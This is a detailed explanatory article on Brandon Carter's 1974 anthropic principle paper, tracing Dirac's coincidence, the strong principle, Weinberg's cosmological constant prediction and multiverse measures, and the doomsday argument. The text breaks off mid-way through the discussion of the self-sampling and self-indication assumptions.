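# Brandon Carter's 1974 paper on the anthropic principle, and its use in reasoning about human extinction

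## What problem did Carter's paper solve, and what is the weak anthropic principle?

The anthropic principle is a rule about evidence. Observers can exist only under certain conditions, so those conditions limit what any observer can expect to see. Brandon Carter, a physicist then at Cambridge, named the rule in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), an eight-page conference paper. Most of the paper is astrophysics, and Carter's immediate aim was to show that a famous numerical coincidence gave no reason to think gravity is growing weaker. The cosmologist George Ellis, in his *Editorial note* to the 2011 reprint, credits the paper with opening the subject to scientific discussion. Philosophers have since applied the same reasoning to how long humanity is likely to last.

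Carter had held these ideas for some years before he published them. In 1967 he circulated a long preprint, *The Significance of Numerical Coincidences in Nature*, in which he derived the sizes and brightnesses of stars from a few physical constants and drew no conclusions about observers. He brought observers into the argument in a second preprint in 1968. On 21 February 1970 he presented the argument at a Princeton meeting organised by the physicist John Wheeler, but still did not publish it. By 1973 C. B. Collins and Stephen Hawking were referring to his ideas in print, and Wheeler asked him to say something "for the record". Carter did so in September 1973 at a symposium in Kraków for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth, and the proceedings appeared in 1974.

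### The Copernican principle

Carter described his talk as a reaction against "exaggerated subservience" to the Copernican principle, the rule that we should not assume we occupy a privileged central position. He accepted the rule but objected that people had stretched it into a "most questionable dogma" that our situation cannot be privileged in any sense. Taken to the limit, the dogma implies that the universe looks much the same from every place and at every time. Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold had built the steady state theory, a rival to the Big Bang, on that assumption.

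Carter thought the dogma untenable for anyone who accepts that life needs special conditions, such as a suitable temperature and chemistry, and that the universe changes over time and varies from place to place. Nearly all of space is too cold and empty for us to live in. Our position therefore has to be unusual in whatever ways our existence requires, though it need not be central.

### Dirac's coincidence and Dicke's reply

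The case that drew Carter in concerned two very large numbers. A proton and an electron attract each other both electrically and gravitationally, and the electric pull is enormously stronger. The age of the universe is also enormous if one counts it in a natural atomic unit of time, about $10^{-23}$ seconds. Peebles, in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016), writes the match as

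$$\frac{e^2}{G m_p m_e} \;\sim\; t\,\frac{m_e c^3}{e^2} \;\sim\; 10^{40}$$

where $e$ is the charge of the electron, $m_p$ and $m_e$ are the masses of the proton and electron, $G$ is Newton's gravitational constant, $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the age of the universe. With today's figure for the age, the two ratios differ by a factor of about 20, which is very little for numbers of this size.

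The physicist Paul Dirac argued in 1937 that this could not be an accident. He assumed, as Kragh explains in *Gravitation and the earth sciences* (2015), that a simple mathematical relation must connect any such very large numbers in nature. The ratio on the right grows as the universe ages. For the relation to hold permanently, the ratio on the left must grow too, so if the atomic constants stay fixed, $G$ must fall in proportion to $1/t$. Gravity would then have been twice as strong when the universe was half its present age.

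Carter read about this coincidence in Bondi's textbook *Cosmology*, which listed several like it as grounds for new physics. He noticed that Dirac had assumed, without saying so, that we are observing at a random moment in cosmic history. It is surprising that the two numbers agree now only if that assumption is true.

The Princeton physicist Robert Dicke had noticed the same gap first. In a 1958 lecture, which Bettini quotes in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, Dicke said that "now" is not a random time. The early universe was essentially all hydrogen. Stars had to make the heavier elements and scatter them before planets like ours could form, which Dicke guessed would take at least a billion years. Living things also need a hot star, and he estimated very roughly that a star can last at most $10^{14}$ years. In a 1961 letter to *Nature*, he put the argument in mathematical form and wrote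 that the age we measure for the universe is "limited by the criteria for the existence of physicists".

Dicke thought Dirac was probably on the right track in proposing that $G$ changes. He worked on his own theory in which $G$ changes slowly, and had his group prepare to track the Moon's motion for signs of the change. He objected only to Dirac's use of the coincidence as evidence for it.

Carter turned Dicke's point into a general rule, the weak anthropic principle. We must take account of the fact, he wrote, that "our location in the universe is necessarily privileged", though only "to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers". "Location" here covers time as well as place. (He paired it with a strong principle, about the constants of the universe itself, which he thought more questionable.)

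### Deriving the age from the life of a star

The reply works only if stars live for about the time given by Dirac's coincidence. Carter shows this in Planck units, which set $G$, $c$ and $\hbar$ (the constant of quantum theory) equal to one, so that every mass and time becomes a pure number. The unit of mass is about $2.2\times10^{-8}$ kilograms and the unit of time about $5.4\times10^{-44}$ seconds. The proton's mass is then about $7.7\times10^{-20}$. The square of this number measures the strength of gravity between two protons, which is weak because the number is so small.

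The steps below follow the 1974 paper and a later essay, Carter's *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning* (2007).

1. *Mass.* A collapsing cloud of gas goes on breaking up or shedding matter until the pieces are small enough for ordinary gas pressure to hold them up. This happens at a mass of roughly $M \approx m_p^{-2}$, or about twice the mass of the Sun.
2. *Luminosity.* In a large, bright star, the light pushing outwards on the electrons comes close to balancing the gravity that pulls the protons inwards. That balance fixes how much light the star gives off for its mass: $L/M \approx m_p m_e^2/e^4$, where $e^2 \approx 1/137$.
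3. *Lifetime.* A star that could turn all its mass into light would last for a time $M/L \approx e^4 (m_p/m_e)^2\, m_p^{-3}$. The factor in front of $m_p^{-3}$ comes to about 180. But burning hydrogen releases only about a hundredth of the mass as energy, which roughly cancels the 180 and leaves a lifetime of about $m_p^{-3}$.
4. *Observers.* Much before that time, no stars have yet made the heavy elements. Much after it, few bright stars remain. So observers should expect to find a universe whose age is of the order of $m_p^{-3}$.

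If we rewrite Dirac's coincidence in Planck units and solve for $t$, we get $e^4/(m_p m_e^2)$, which is exactly the $M/L$ of step 3. His two large numbers agree when the age of the universe is about the time a bright star would take to burn all its mass, if it could. The expansion rate of a Big Bang universe is roughly one over its age, so the same estimate also predicts that rate. Carter remarked in 1983 that a better theory of stars would have allowed someone to predict the rate's order of magnitude before Edwin Hubble measured it.

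In ordinary units the numbers look like this:

| Quantity | In Planck units | In ordinary units |
|---|---|---|
| Typical stellar mass, $m_p^{-2}$ | $1.7\times10^{38}$ | 1.9 times the Sun's mass |
| Predicted age, $m_p^{-3}$ | $2.2\times10^{57}$ | 4 million years |
| Observed age | $8\times10^{60}$ | 13.8 billion years |

The prediction is too small by a factor of more than three thousand, but Carter counts it as a success because he claims agreement only "within a few powers of ten". That tolerance is fair because he wants to identify which power of the proton mass governs the age. The powers on either side of his, $m_p^{-2}$ and $m_p^{-4}$, give about nine millionths of a second and some $5\times10^{25}$ years. Each is about nineteen orders of magnitude from his prediction, so an error of three or four orders could not point to the wrong power.

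Much of the shortfall also has a known cause. Step 2 holds for large, bright stars, which Carter used because their formula is simple and because such stars made our heavy elements. These stars burn out within millions of years. The Sun lasts longer because brightness falls much faster than mass among smaller stars. In the 1967 preprint, output is proportional to mass for the heaviest stars, to the cube of the mass for lighter ones, and to its fifth power for still lighter ones. At about the Sun's mass, those formulas give roughly a thousandth of the output that step 2 would give, so the fuel lasts about a thousand times longer, for billions of years.

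In step 4, the lower limit on the universe's age is strict because observers can't exist without heavy elements. The upper limit is not strict, since Dicke's own figure for the longest-lived stars would allow observers when the universe is thousands of times older than it is now. To expect an age near the lower end, we must also assume that observers are more numerous while bright stars are common, and that we should expect to be where observers are numerous. In 1974 Carter wrote only that the present age is "most likely" to be of the order of a typical stellar lifetime. By 2007 he was calling the weighting by numbers of observers the essential content of the principle. This weighting assumes more than the sentence he published in 1974, and the doomsday argument depends on it.

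### Mice, rats and Bayes's rule

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, restated the dispute in terms of probability. Two notions do the work. The *prior* of a hypothesis is its probability before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes's rule says how to combine them when comparing hypotheses A and B in the light of evidence E:

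$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The odds after the evidence equal the ratio of likelihoods times the odds before.

Carter's example is a barn that is losing wheat. Under theory A, mice are largely responsible, and under theory B, the culprits are almost exclusively rats. The two theories seem equally plausible. Someone sets a trap, and the first animal in it is a mouse. Suppose a mouse would be the first arrival with probability 0.9 under theory A and 0.1 under theory B. The odds move from even to nine to one in favour of theory A. But suppose the trap is an ordinary mousetrap, too small to catch a rat. It will then catch a mouse under either theory, unless mice are so rare that it catches nothing. Both likelihoods are close to 1, their ratio is 1, and the odds stay even.

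The mistake lies in using the wrong likelihoods. Carter distinguishes *original* probabilities, which come straight from the abstract theory, from *selected* ones, which also take into account how the evidence reached us. If S stands for all the conditions of selection, then

$$P_{\text{selected}}(E) = P_{\text{original}}(E \mid S)$$

and Bayes's rule needs the selected kind. Experimenters know this well where their instruments are concerned. Carter's addition was that S must include the conditions for the experimenter's own existence. The resulting bias is an *observation selection effect*: it arises because only some situations contain anyone able to observe them.

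Life on Earth is the clearest example. Earth is the only obviously habitable planet we have examined, and it has life, but this is not evidence that life is either common or rare on such planets. The first planet we examine is bound to be our own, and our own is bound to have life, however rare life may be elsewhere. Finding life on a second planet, picked at random, would be evidence that it is common. Francis Crick made the same point in 1981. He knew of no name for the error of inferring from Earth that life is common, so he suggested "the statistical fallacy".

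Dirac's argument has the same form. Let A be the hypothesis that gravity weakens as $1/t$, B the hypothesis that it stays constant, and E the match between the age of the universe and the strength of gravity. Under A the match holds at all times, so the original likelihood of E is about 1. Under B it holds only during one era, so the original likelihood, for a randomly chosen moment, is tiny. The original likelihoods strongly favor A, but the selected likelihood under B is also about 1, because observers like us appear only in roughly that era. The match therefore doesn't change the odds between A and B, and constant gravity keeps whatever advantage it had before.

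One objection is that there might be forms of life that need no star and could flourish in other eras. Carter answers that we already know we are not among them, and can include that knowledge in S. He adds that treating it as evidence instead gives the same result. If most observers need no star, our being star-based is improbable, but equally so under constant and weakening gravity, so the ratio is still about 1. To change the ratio, Dirac's defender would need a reason to think that weakening gravity favours star-based life in particular. Unless we know what the other life is like, a defender of constant gravity could claim the same for their own theory with equal justification.

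### What the measurements found

None of this proves that gravity is constant, and Carter did not say it did. When a member of the Kraków audience asked why anything in nature should be constant, Carter replied that the evidence was "less conclusive" for gravity than for other constants.

The evidence against Dirac's hypothesis soon became much better. The hypothesis implies that gravity weakens by about one part in $10^{10}$ each year, a rate given in *The fundamental constants and their variation*, an early review by the physicist Jean-Philippe Uzan. The Moon would then be moving away, and its month lengthening, faster than tides alone would cause. Astronomers have timed laser pulses to the Moon and back for more than fifty years. An analysis in 1976 already put any change in gravity below three parts in $10^{11}$ a year. The best result that Uzan (2024) lists in *Fundamental constants*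 is $(-5.0 \pm 9.6)\times10^{-15}$ a year, which is consistent with no change and about ten thousand times smaller than Dirac needed. *NovaMoon* (2026), a proposal for a reference station on the lunar surface, still gives that as the limit to improve on. Stronger gravity in the past would also have made the Sun burn faster, and under Dirac's hypothesis it would have run out of fuel by now.

### Is the principle a tautology?

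Observers find themselves where observers can exist. Since this is true by definition, critics have asked how it could have any bearing on gravity. Carter conceded much of this. In 1983 he described the practical upshot of the principle as "almost tautological", and in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (2004) he agreed that the version in which life exists only where it can survive is a mere tautology.

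Yet Dirac had correct numbers and still reached a false conclusion because he left out this trivial condition. The condition yields nothing without stellar physics, which determines when carbon becomes available and how long stars shine. The principle shows where these facts enter the calculation. Ellis similarly replies that selection effects matter a great deal in science and that working them out is far from trivial.

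Dirac did not accept the correction even when Dicke spelled it out. In his published reply he admitted that he had no decisive argument against it, but he preferred his own hypothesis because it let habitable planets exist forever and so allowed "the possibility of eternal life". Carter takes this as proof that the principle has substance, since a competent physicist could understand it and still reason otherwise.

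In the 2004 talk, Carter goes further and presents the episode as a contest between two rules for setting priors. One rule spreads our possible locations evenly over all of space and time, and the other spreads them evenly over observers. He says the Moon measurements settled the contest in favor of the second. This gives the principle too much credit, because the measurements refuted Dirac's hypothesis about gravity, and most physicists had expected gravity to be constant anyway. The principle only removed a bad argument for varying gravity, and Carter conceded in 2007 that in this case it "ultimately contributes nothing new".

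## What does the strong anthropic principle claim, and can it explain anything?

Carter could explain Dirac's coincidence by considering only when in cosmic history we live. Another coincidence on Bondi's list, between the density of the universe and its expansion rate, led him to ask what kind of universe could contain us. For this he used the strong anthropic principle: the universe, including its basic constants, must "admit the creation of observers within it at some stage".

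"Must" here marks an inference. Lewis and Barnes (2021), in *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"*, compare it to saying there is frost on the ground, so it must be cold outside. The frost is evidence of the cold rather than its cause or purpose. In the same way, we exist, so the universe must have properties that allow us to. Carter made the point by adapting Descartes to read *cogito ergo mundus talis est* ("I think, therefore the world is such as it is"). Some later writers used his term for the idea that someone designed the universe for our kind of life. Carter replied in 2004 that this contradicts what he meant, and that he would call it a "finality principle".

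### Predicting the density of the universe

In Planck units, the average density of matter, $\rho$, is roughly equal to the square of the expansion rate, $H$. The Big Bang theory that Carter used relates the two by

$$H^2 = \frac{8\pi}{3}\rho - \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ measures the curvature of space. The coincidence therefore holds as long as the curvature is not large compared with the density. Carter used our existence to limit the curvature on both sides.

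If $\kappa$ is positive, gravity eventually halts the expansion and the universe collapses, sooner if the curvature is greater. Observers can exist only after some stars have lived and died, so the universe has to last at least a stellar lifetime, roughly $m_p^{-3}$, which rules out large positive values of $\kappa$.

If $\kappa$ is negative, the universe expands forever, and may expand too fast for galaxies to form. Galaxies grew from patches of gas slightly denser than their surroundings. These patches could start to grow only once matter outweighed radiation and the gas had cooled enough to escape the radiation's pressure. If the curvature had been strongly negative by then, even the dense patches would have kept expanding and never condensed into galaxies.

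Between these limits, $\rho$ and $H^2$ should still be of similar size when the universe is about one stellar lifetime old, which is when we should expect to observe it. But the argument would fail if the number of protons and neutrons per photon were far larger. That number is close to $\sqrt{m_p}$, or about $3\times10^{-10}$, and Carter had no explanation for this. He called it a "much more striking and fundamental" coincidence than the one he was predicting.

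He also allowed that a deeper theory might require the curvature to be zero. In 1981 the physicist Alan Guth proposed a theory of roughly this kind, called inflation, in which a brief burst of extremely fast expansion stretches space until it is almost flat. If inflation happened, it explains the small curvature without reference to observers.

### Prediction and explanation

Carter thought that a prediction from the weak principle can be a complete explanation. In Dicke's argument, for example, the early and late eras of the universe are as real as ours, so we only need to know why we find ourselves in this one. The strong principle lets us infer from our existence that the constants of nature lie in a range that permits observers, but it doesn't explain why a universe with such constants exists.

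The prediction may still be useful. Ellis gives the example of Fred Hoyle, who worked out in the 1950s that stars could make enough carbon only if the carbon nucleus had an energy level near 7.68 million electronvolts. Experimenters soon found that level. One could have predicted it from the existence of carbon-based observers, although Hoyle seems to have made that connection only later.

Carter proposed "as a last resort" that we could turn a strong prediction into an explanation by thinking of a *world ensemble*, a set of universes with all conceivable initial conditions and constants. Physicists now usually call it a multiverse. Observers can exist only in some of these universes, which Carter called the "cognizable" subset. If all the universes in this subset have some feature, every observer will see it. If only most of them have it, we also need a probability measure, a rule for how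 much weight to give each group of universes, because "most" has no definite meaning in an infinite ensemble without one.

Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) point out in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* that the calculation gives the same probabilities whether the other universes exist or merely could have existed. A real ensemble, if it is large and varied enough, also guarantees that some universe has observers.

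### Why is gravity so weak?

Carter tried this kind of explanation on the weakness of gravity. Energy leaves large, hot stars mainly as radiation, while in small, cool stars rising hot gas carries it out by convection. Carter explained the difference in the 1967 preprint. A star's surface cannot become much cooler than the temperature at which its gas starts to ionise, because cooler gas is nearly transparent and lets heat through from below. If radiation alone cannot keep the surface that warm, convection supplies the rest of the heat.

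We can find the dividing line by comparing two temperatures. Leaving out numerical factors that roughly cancel, radiation alone would hold the surface of a typical star at a temperature $T_s$ given by $T_s^4 \sim e^4 m_e^2 m_p^3$. The gas ionises at about $e^4 m_e$. The two are equal when $m_p^3 \sim e^{12} m_e^2$. Physicists usually write this with $\alpha = e^2$ for the strength of electricity and $\alpha_G = m_p^2$ for the strength of gravity:

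$$\alpha_G \sim \alpha^{12}\left(\frac{m_e}{m_p}\right)^4$$

The right-hand side is $2.0\times10^{-39}$, and the actual strength of gravity is $5.9\times10^{-39}$. *Anthropic Estimates of the Charge and Mass of the Proton* (Page, 2003) gives the ratio as 2.944. Our universe is close enough to the line to have both kinds of star. With much weaker gravity, all ordinary stars would be convective, and with much stronger gravity they would all be radiative. Because $\alpha$ is raised to the twelfth power, increasing it by a tenth would triple the right-hand side.

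Carter then guessed that planets form only around stars that go through a strongly convective phase when young. He saw a possible hint of this in the fact that larger stars leave this phase early and keep more of their spin. If he was right, much stronger gravity would mean no planets and presumably no observers. If the measure on the ensemble also favours forces with strengths close to one, most observers would find gravity about as strong as it can be without preventing planets, which is roughly what we find.

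Later evidence counts against the guess about planets as a strict rule. In 2021 astronomers reported a planet orbiting b Centauri, a pair of stars with a combined mass six to ten times the Sun's, and the larger star is clearly radiative. The planet is a gas giant very far from its stars, so it doesn't show that a rocky, habitable planet could form there. Carter still thought in 2004 that convection was probably important for making planets, and Uzan mentions that winds from young convective stars may help rocky planets to form. But Carter's explanation requires that stronger gravity would make habitable planets very rare, and nobody has shown that.

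### Carter's doubts, and a change of definitions

Carter never fully endorsed the strong principle. In 1974 he said he would be happier if someone derived the constants from a deeper mathematical theory. In 1983 he wrote that he would not defend the strong principle with the same conviction as the weak one. First, it might not apply, because a unified theory might leave no constants free to vary, or unfamiliar forms of life might exist with constants that would rule out ours. Second, it yields predictions only if we assume an ensemble that he found "not particularly plausible".

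Carter also regretted the word "anthropic", which suggests that the principle is only about humans. He thought "self-selection principle" might have been a better name for the weak form and "cognition principle" for the strong form.

John Barrow and Frank Tipler then changed the definitions in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), which became the standard reference. In their weak principle, the observed values of *all* physical quantities are "restricted by the requirement that there exist sites where carbon-based life can evolve". This includes the constants of nature, which Carter had left to the strong principle. Their strong principle is worded much like Carter's, and Ellis treats the two as essentially the same. Lewis and Barnes disagree, because Barrow and Tipler allowed its "must" to mean that a designer made the universe, or that observers are needed to bring it into being.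 Both readings go far beyond Carter's inference.

They also added a "final" principle, which holds that intelligent information-processing must arise and will never die out. The critic Martin Gardner renamed it the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle. According to Bettini, people came to associate anthropic reasoning with cosmic purpose mainly after this book, whereas the idea of many worlds had been part of that reasoning from the start.

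The labels "weak" and "strong" are still unreliable. The best-known application of anthropic reasoning to a constant of nature is Steven Weinberg's argument about the cosmological constant. Weinberg and his co-authors said that it used "a weak form of the anthropic principle", while Carter classed it as strong. Both labels make sense, because the argument is about our location (weak) if the constant varies between regions of one vast universe, and about which universe we are in (strong) if it varies between universes.

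### Weinberg's prediction

The cosmological constant acts as an energy density of empty space, and a positive one makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Rough estimates from particle physics give a value some 120 orders of magnitude too large. In 1987, when the constant was still too small for anyone to measure, Weinberg asked how large it could be without preventing galaxies. Matter thins out as space expands, but the energy of empty space does not. Once that energy dominates, any clump of matter that has not yet collapsed never will. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, give the condition for collapse as

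$$\delta \ge \left(\frac{729\,\rho_V}{500\,\bar\rho}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $\rho_V$ is the energy density of empty space, and $\delta$ is the fraction by which the clump exceeds the average density of matter, $\bar\rho$, at the time when atoms first formed.

This gives only a loose upper limit. Astronomers have seen galaxies that formed when matter was at least 125 times as dense as it is now, so $\rho_V$ could be about 125 times the present density of matter. The measured value is little more than twice the present density.

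For a sharper prediction, Martel and colleagues asked what a typical observer would measure. They took the number of observers to be proportional to $F(\rho_V)$, the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\rho_V) \propto F(\rho_V)\,P_{\text{prior}}(\rho_V)$$

They assumed a flat prior, meaning that all values in the range that permits galaxies are equally likely. This range is tiny compared with the range that particle physics suggests, and no known physics makes zero a special value within it. They compared zero here to zero degrees Fahrenheit, at which nothing particular happens to Antarctic ice.

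Ellis reports that Weinberg and his colleagues concluded, before the measurement, that anthropic reasoning could not explain a cosmological constant contributing much less than 0.6 of the critical density, the density at which space is flat. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating, and the figure turned out to be about 0.7. This was a success, though the value is low compared with what their method predicts. In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, the physicist Lee Smolin notes that the method gives a 5% or 12% chance of a value this small, depending on technical assumptions.

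Newer models of galaxies have made the measured cosmological constant look less typical. *Testing anthropic reasoning for the cosmological constant* (2016), which counted observers by the mass of stars, put the chance of a value as small as ours at 6.7%. Sorini and colleagues followed star formation into the far future and found that it declines only slowly as the constant increases. At the measured value, about 27% of ordinary matter eventually turns into stars, and the share falls below 5% only when the constant is more than a hundred times larger. Typical observers should therefore see a much larger constant than we do. The median is 539 times ours, and the chance of a value as small as ours is 0.5%. They conclude that either the approach is invalid or other parameters vary too.

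Letting other parameters vary does not obviously help the anthropic explanation. If the early universe could be less smooth, galaxies would form sooner and could do so with a larger cosmological constant. Anthony Aguirre's *The Cold Big-Bang Cosmology as a Counter-example to Several Anthropic Arguments* describes universes with much less radiation, where the first structures form so early that the limit on the constant rises to about 17 orders of magnitude above the observed value. The explanation then works only if such universes are extremely rare in the ensemble.

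### Objections to the multiverse

Some physicists see anthropic explanations as giving up on physics. Roger Penrose complained that theorists invoke the principle "whenever they do not have a good enough theory". Sorini and colleagues agree that the search for deeper theories should continue, but point out that astronomers use the same reasoning without controversy when they define the habitable zone around a star. Carr and Rees had already argued in 1979 that even if a deeper theory fixed every constant, it would still be remarkable that those values permit life.

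A more serious complaint is that nobody can observe the other universes. Sorini and colleagues answer that a theory of the ensemble predicts a range of likely values, so a universe far outside that range counts against the theory. Sandora (2019), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, looks for such tests in biology. If life depends on how long its star lasts, or on the size of its planet, then our universe would be a very unlikely place for an observer, which would count heavily against the multiverse hypothesis. A later paper in the series, *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025), acknowledges that these predictions can be very sensitive to assumptions about habitability.

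Tests like these can count against a multiverse, but passing them supports it less than it seems to. Suppose there is only one universe, and its cosmological constant was drawn at random from the same flat prior. Carter's rule still requires us to take our existence into account, and once we do, a value as small as ours is just as likely as it is in the multiverse. So we can't use the measured value to decide between the two. A multiverse has the advantage only if we also count the existence of observers as something that needs explaining.

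The hardest problem is choosing the measure, the rule for counting universes. In the most popular version of the multiverse, inflation always continues somewhere and produces infinitely many "bubble" universes. Proportions in an infinite set depend on how one counts. If we list the whole numbers in order, half of them are even. If we list two odd numbers for every even one, we never run out of either kind, but only a third of the list is even. Likewise, different ways of counting bubbles give different predictions. Under one rule, in *Cosmological measure with volume averaging and the vacuum energy problem* (2012), an observer is certain to measure a cosmological constant of exactly zero, but the value we measure is not zero.

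Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, describes another awkward result. In a bubble that expands forever, random fluctuations will occasionally produce a brain with false memories. Given unlimited time, there will be infinitely many such brains, so by the simplest way of counting we should expect to be one of them.

*Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) reports the more hopeful finding that most approaches to the measure lead to similar conclusions. But every region in its model ends up with the same physics, which makes the problem easier than when the constants vary.

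As of 2026, according to Janssen, physicists have no agreed explanation for the size of the cosmological constant. Many reject the multiverse because it requires so many unseen universes and means giving up hope of a unique theory. Janssen thinks the evidence favours it, but grants that experiments have not confirmed string theory, which is supposed to supply the different constants. Carter said in 1974 that he would take the ensemble of universes seriously if the anthropic limits on all the constants were strict and physicists failed to derive the constants from anything deeper. Physicists have so far failed to derive them, but observers could still exist with a cosmological constant hundreds of times larger than ours, so at least one of the limits is far from strict.

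## How did Carter's principle lead to the doomsday argument, and is that argument sound?

The doomsday argument extends Carter's reasoning from the age of the universe to the future of humanity. Everyone has a *birth rank*, a position in the order of all human births. For people alive today, it is between 50 and 100 billion. That rank would put us among the very first humans if humanity fills the galaxy, but it would be ordinary if humanity dies out soon. Proponents conclude that a much larger future population is less likely than we would otherwise think.

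### Where the argument came from

Carter's 1974 paper does not contain the doomsday argument. Writers often credit the argument to his 1983 paper, but that paper is about evolution. The closest it comes is a remark Carter made in the printed discussion at the end. W. H. McCrea had asked whether Carter's theory needed a catastrophe, and Carter answered that the word would better suit a man-made ecological disaster. He said that one might well discuss such a disaster using the anthropic principle, but that it had nothing directly to do with his paper.

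Carter himself later made it less clear whether he had published the argument. In 2007 he wrote that he had first made the prediction about 25 years earlier, and cited the 1983 paper for it. He gives a clearer account in *Doomsday Revisited* (2022), where he says he put the argument forward some 40 years earlier, at a Cambridge meeting organised by Martin Rees, "but did not publish" it. This fits other reports. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, refer to his "largely unpublished lectures", and the philosopher John Leslie wrote that Carter "kept fairly quiet" about the argument.

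Leslie had heard of the doomsday argument as a rumour, through Frank Tipler. According to Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), Leslie's 1989 article was the first clear statement of it in print. The astrophysicist Richard Gott found a version independently and published it in 1993.

### The assumption Carter added

The doomsday argument depends on a rule that Carter later added to his 1974 principle, which gives all observers equal weight. Under this rule, before looking at the evidence, you are as likely to be any one human as any other, including people who will live after us. The 1974 principle alone doesn't rule out any birth rank, meaning a person's place in the order of all human births, because every rank is compatible with the existence of the person who has it.

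In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (1996) explains the effect of this rule with two urns. One holds ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you don't know which is which. You draw ball number 7 from the left urn. If the odds were even before the draw, the probability that the left urn holds ten balls is now 99.999%.

The standard doomsday case replaces balls with people. Suppose there are only two possibilities, equally likely at the outset: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion. You then take into account that you are among the first 200 billion. This is certain if the total is small, and has a probability of 1/1000 if the total is large. By Bayes's rule,

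$$P(\text{small} \mid \text{early}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{1}{1000}} = \frac{1000}{1001}$$

Even if you began with only a 5% probability for the small total, you would end with about 98%, because an early rank is a thousand times more probable if the total is small than if it is large. Any particular rank is improbable, but this doesn't affect the result.

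One objection is that you never drew your rank from an urn and have always known roughly when you live. Bostrom answers by imagining that you have forgotten your rank. Learning that it was above 200 billion would prove that the total is large, so learning that it is below 200 billion must count at least somewhat in favour of the small total. This is correct, but it shows only which way your beliefs should move when you recover your memory. Much of the later dispute is about what you should have believed while you had amnesia.

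Sober (2003), in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, objects that any claim about how we came to be sampled is empirical and has consequences we can test. Defenders reply that their equal weights express ignorance rather than describe a physical lottery. A game-show contestant likewise gives each of three closed doors a probability of one third without supposing that anyone chose the prize door at random.

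### Forecasts by Gott, Leslie and Carter

Gott's version needs no list of hypotheses. If your place in human history is random, there is a 95% chance that you are not in the first or last 2.5% of it. Suppose you are right at the 2.5% mark. Then 97.5% of births are still to come, which is 39 times as many as have happened. At the other end, future births are only 1/39 of past births. Gott's 95% interval is therefore

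$$\tfrac{1}{39}\,n_{\text{past}} < n_{\text{future}} < 39\,n_{\text{past}}$$

With 60 billion past births, the rule gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion future ones. At about 130 million births a year, roughly today's rate, humanity would last between 12 and 18,000 more years. Gott also applied the rule directly to time. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so he estimated it would last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

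Gott's rule leaves out everything we know about a thing except how long it has lasted. Bostrom imagines a terrorist who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight and has the explosives in the truck. The terrorist should not use Stonehenge's age of thousands of years to predict that it will last for centuries more. Gott later said that he was assuming a prior that gives equal probability to each tenfold range of lifetimes. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, checked this prior against Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 and found that their running times did not fit it. For a show only days old, Gott's rule gave a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but only 78% of such shows did.

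Leslie's version of the argument relies heavily on prior probabilities. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) first estimated the risk of extinction within five centuries at 5%, which he called a "guesstimate". The dangers he considered included nuclear war, engineered diseases, runaway warming, accidents in high-energy physics and the replacement of humans by computers. Some people working on artificial intelligence thought this replacement might be good, but Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious.

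The doomsday argument then raised Leslie's probability of extinction soon from 5% to 40%. In odds, that is a change from 1:19 to 2:3, so he treated our birth rank as about 13 times more probable if extinction comes soon, a much smaller factor than the thousand in the standard case. Leslie thought the argument would lose some of its force if the world is indeterministic, because there may not yet be any fact about how long humanity will last. McCutcheon (2018), in *What, Precisely, is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, quotes several passages from Leslie's book that make this point.

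Carter later softened his own forecast. At the Cambridge meeting he had assumed that population always doubled about once a generation. If so, about as many people would be alive now as had ever lived before, and growth would have to end drastically within a few generations. He then saw from United Nations estimates that the assumption was wrong, because doublings used to take far longer. The number of people who lived during each doubling had stayed roughly constant, at about 10 billion. There have been about ten doublings since our species appeared, so about 100 billion people have lived, and he expects a similar number in future.

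The argument limits the number of future births, not the number of years humanity will last. At today's rate, we would reach another 100 billion births in under 800 years. But if births fell by 0.13% a year, future births would never pass 100 billion, however long humanity lasted. Carter therefore presents a gradual decline in population as the alternative to catastrophe, and in 2007 he wrote that this decline seemed to have begun in some developed countries. He finds the argument "relatively encouraging" about the near future, because if a world war wiped us out in our lifetimes, we would be among the last ten billion or so humans, which would also be an unusual position.

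### Dyson's objection

The physicist Freeman Dyson rejected the argument in *Nature* in 1996. According to Carter's 2004 reconstruction, Dyson gave zero prior probability to being anyone other than himself. Anyone who reasons this way treats their birth rank as certain however long humanity lasts, so it cannot favour a short future over a long one.

Carter calls this the "autocentric principle". He concedes that it is logically admissible but thinks it is useless for prediction, and he says it draws an artificial line between oneself and other people who are plainly comparable. He also accuses Dyson of wishful thinking, as he had accused Dirac.

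The comparison with Dirac is unfair. If we assign probability only to our own position, the match between Dirac's large numbers is certain whether gravity is constant or weakening. The match is therefore not evidence for either hypothesis, and Dicke's reply required only that. So someone can accept the correction Carter published in 1974 and still refuse to treat themselves as a random human.

### Does your existence count as evidence?

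Other critics accept equal weighting but think the doomsday argument applies only half of it. Bostrom named the two assumptions at issue. The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist in your *reference class*, the group you count yourself in. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is that you should treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If one hypothesis implies a thousand times as many observers as another, SIA multiplies its odds by a thousand.

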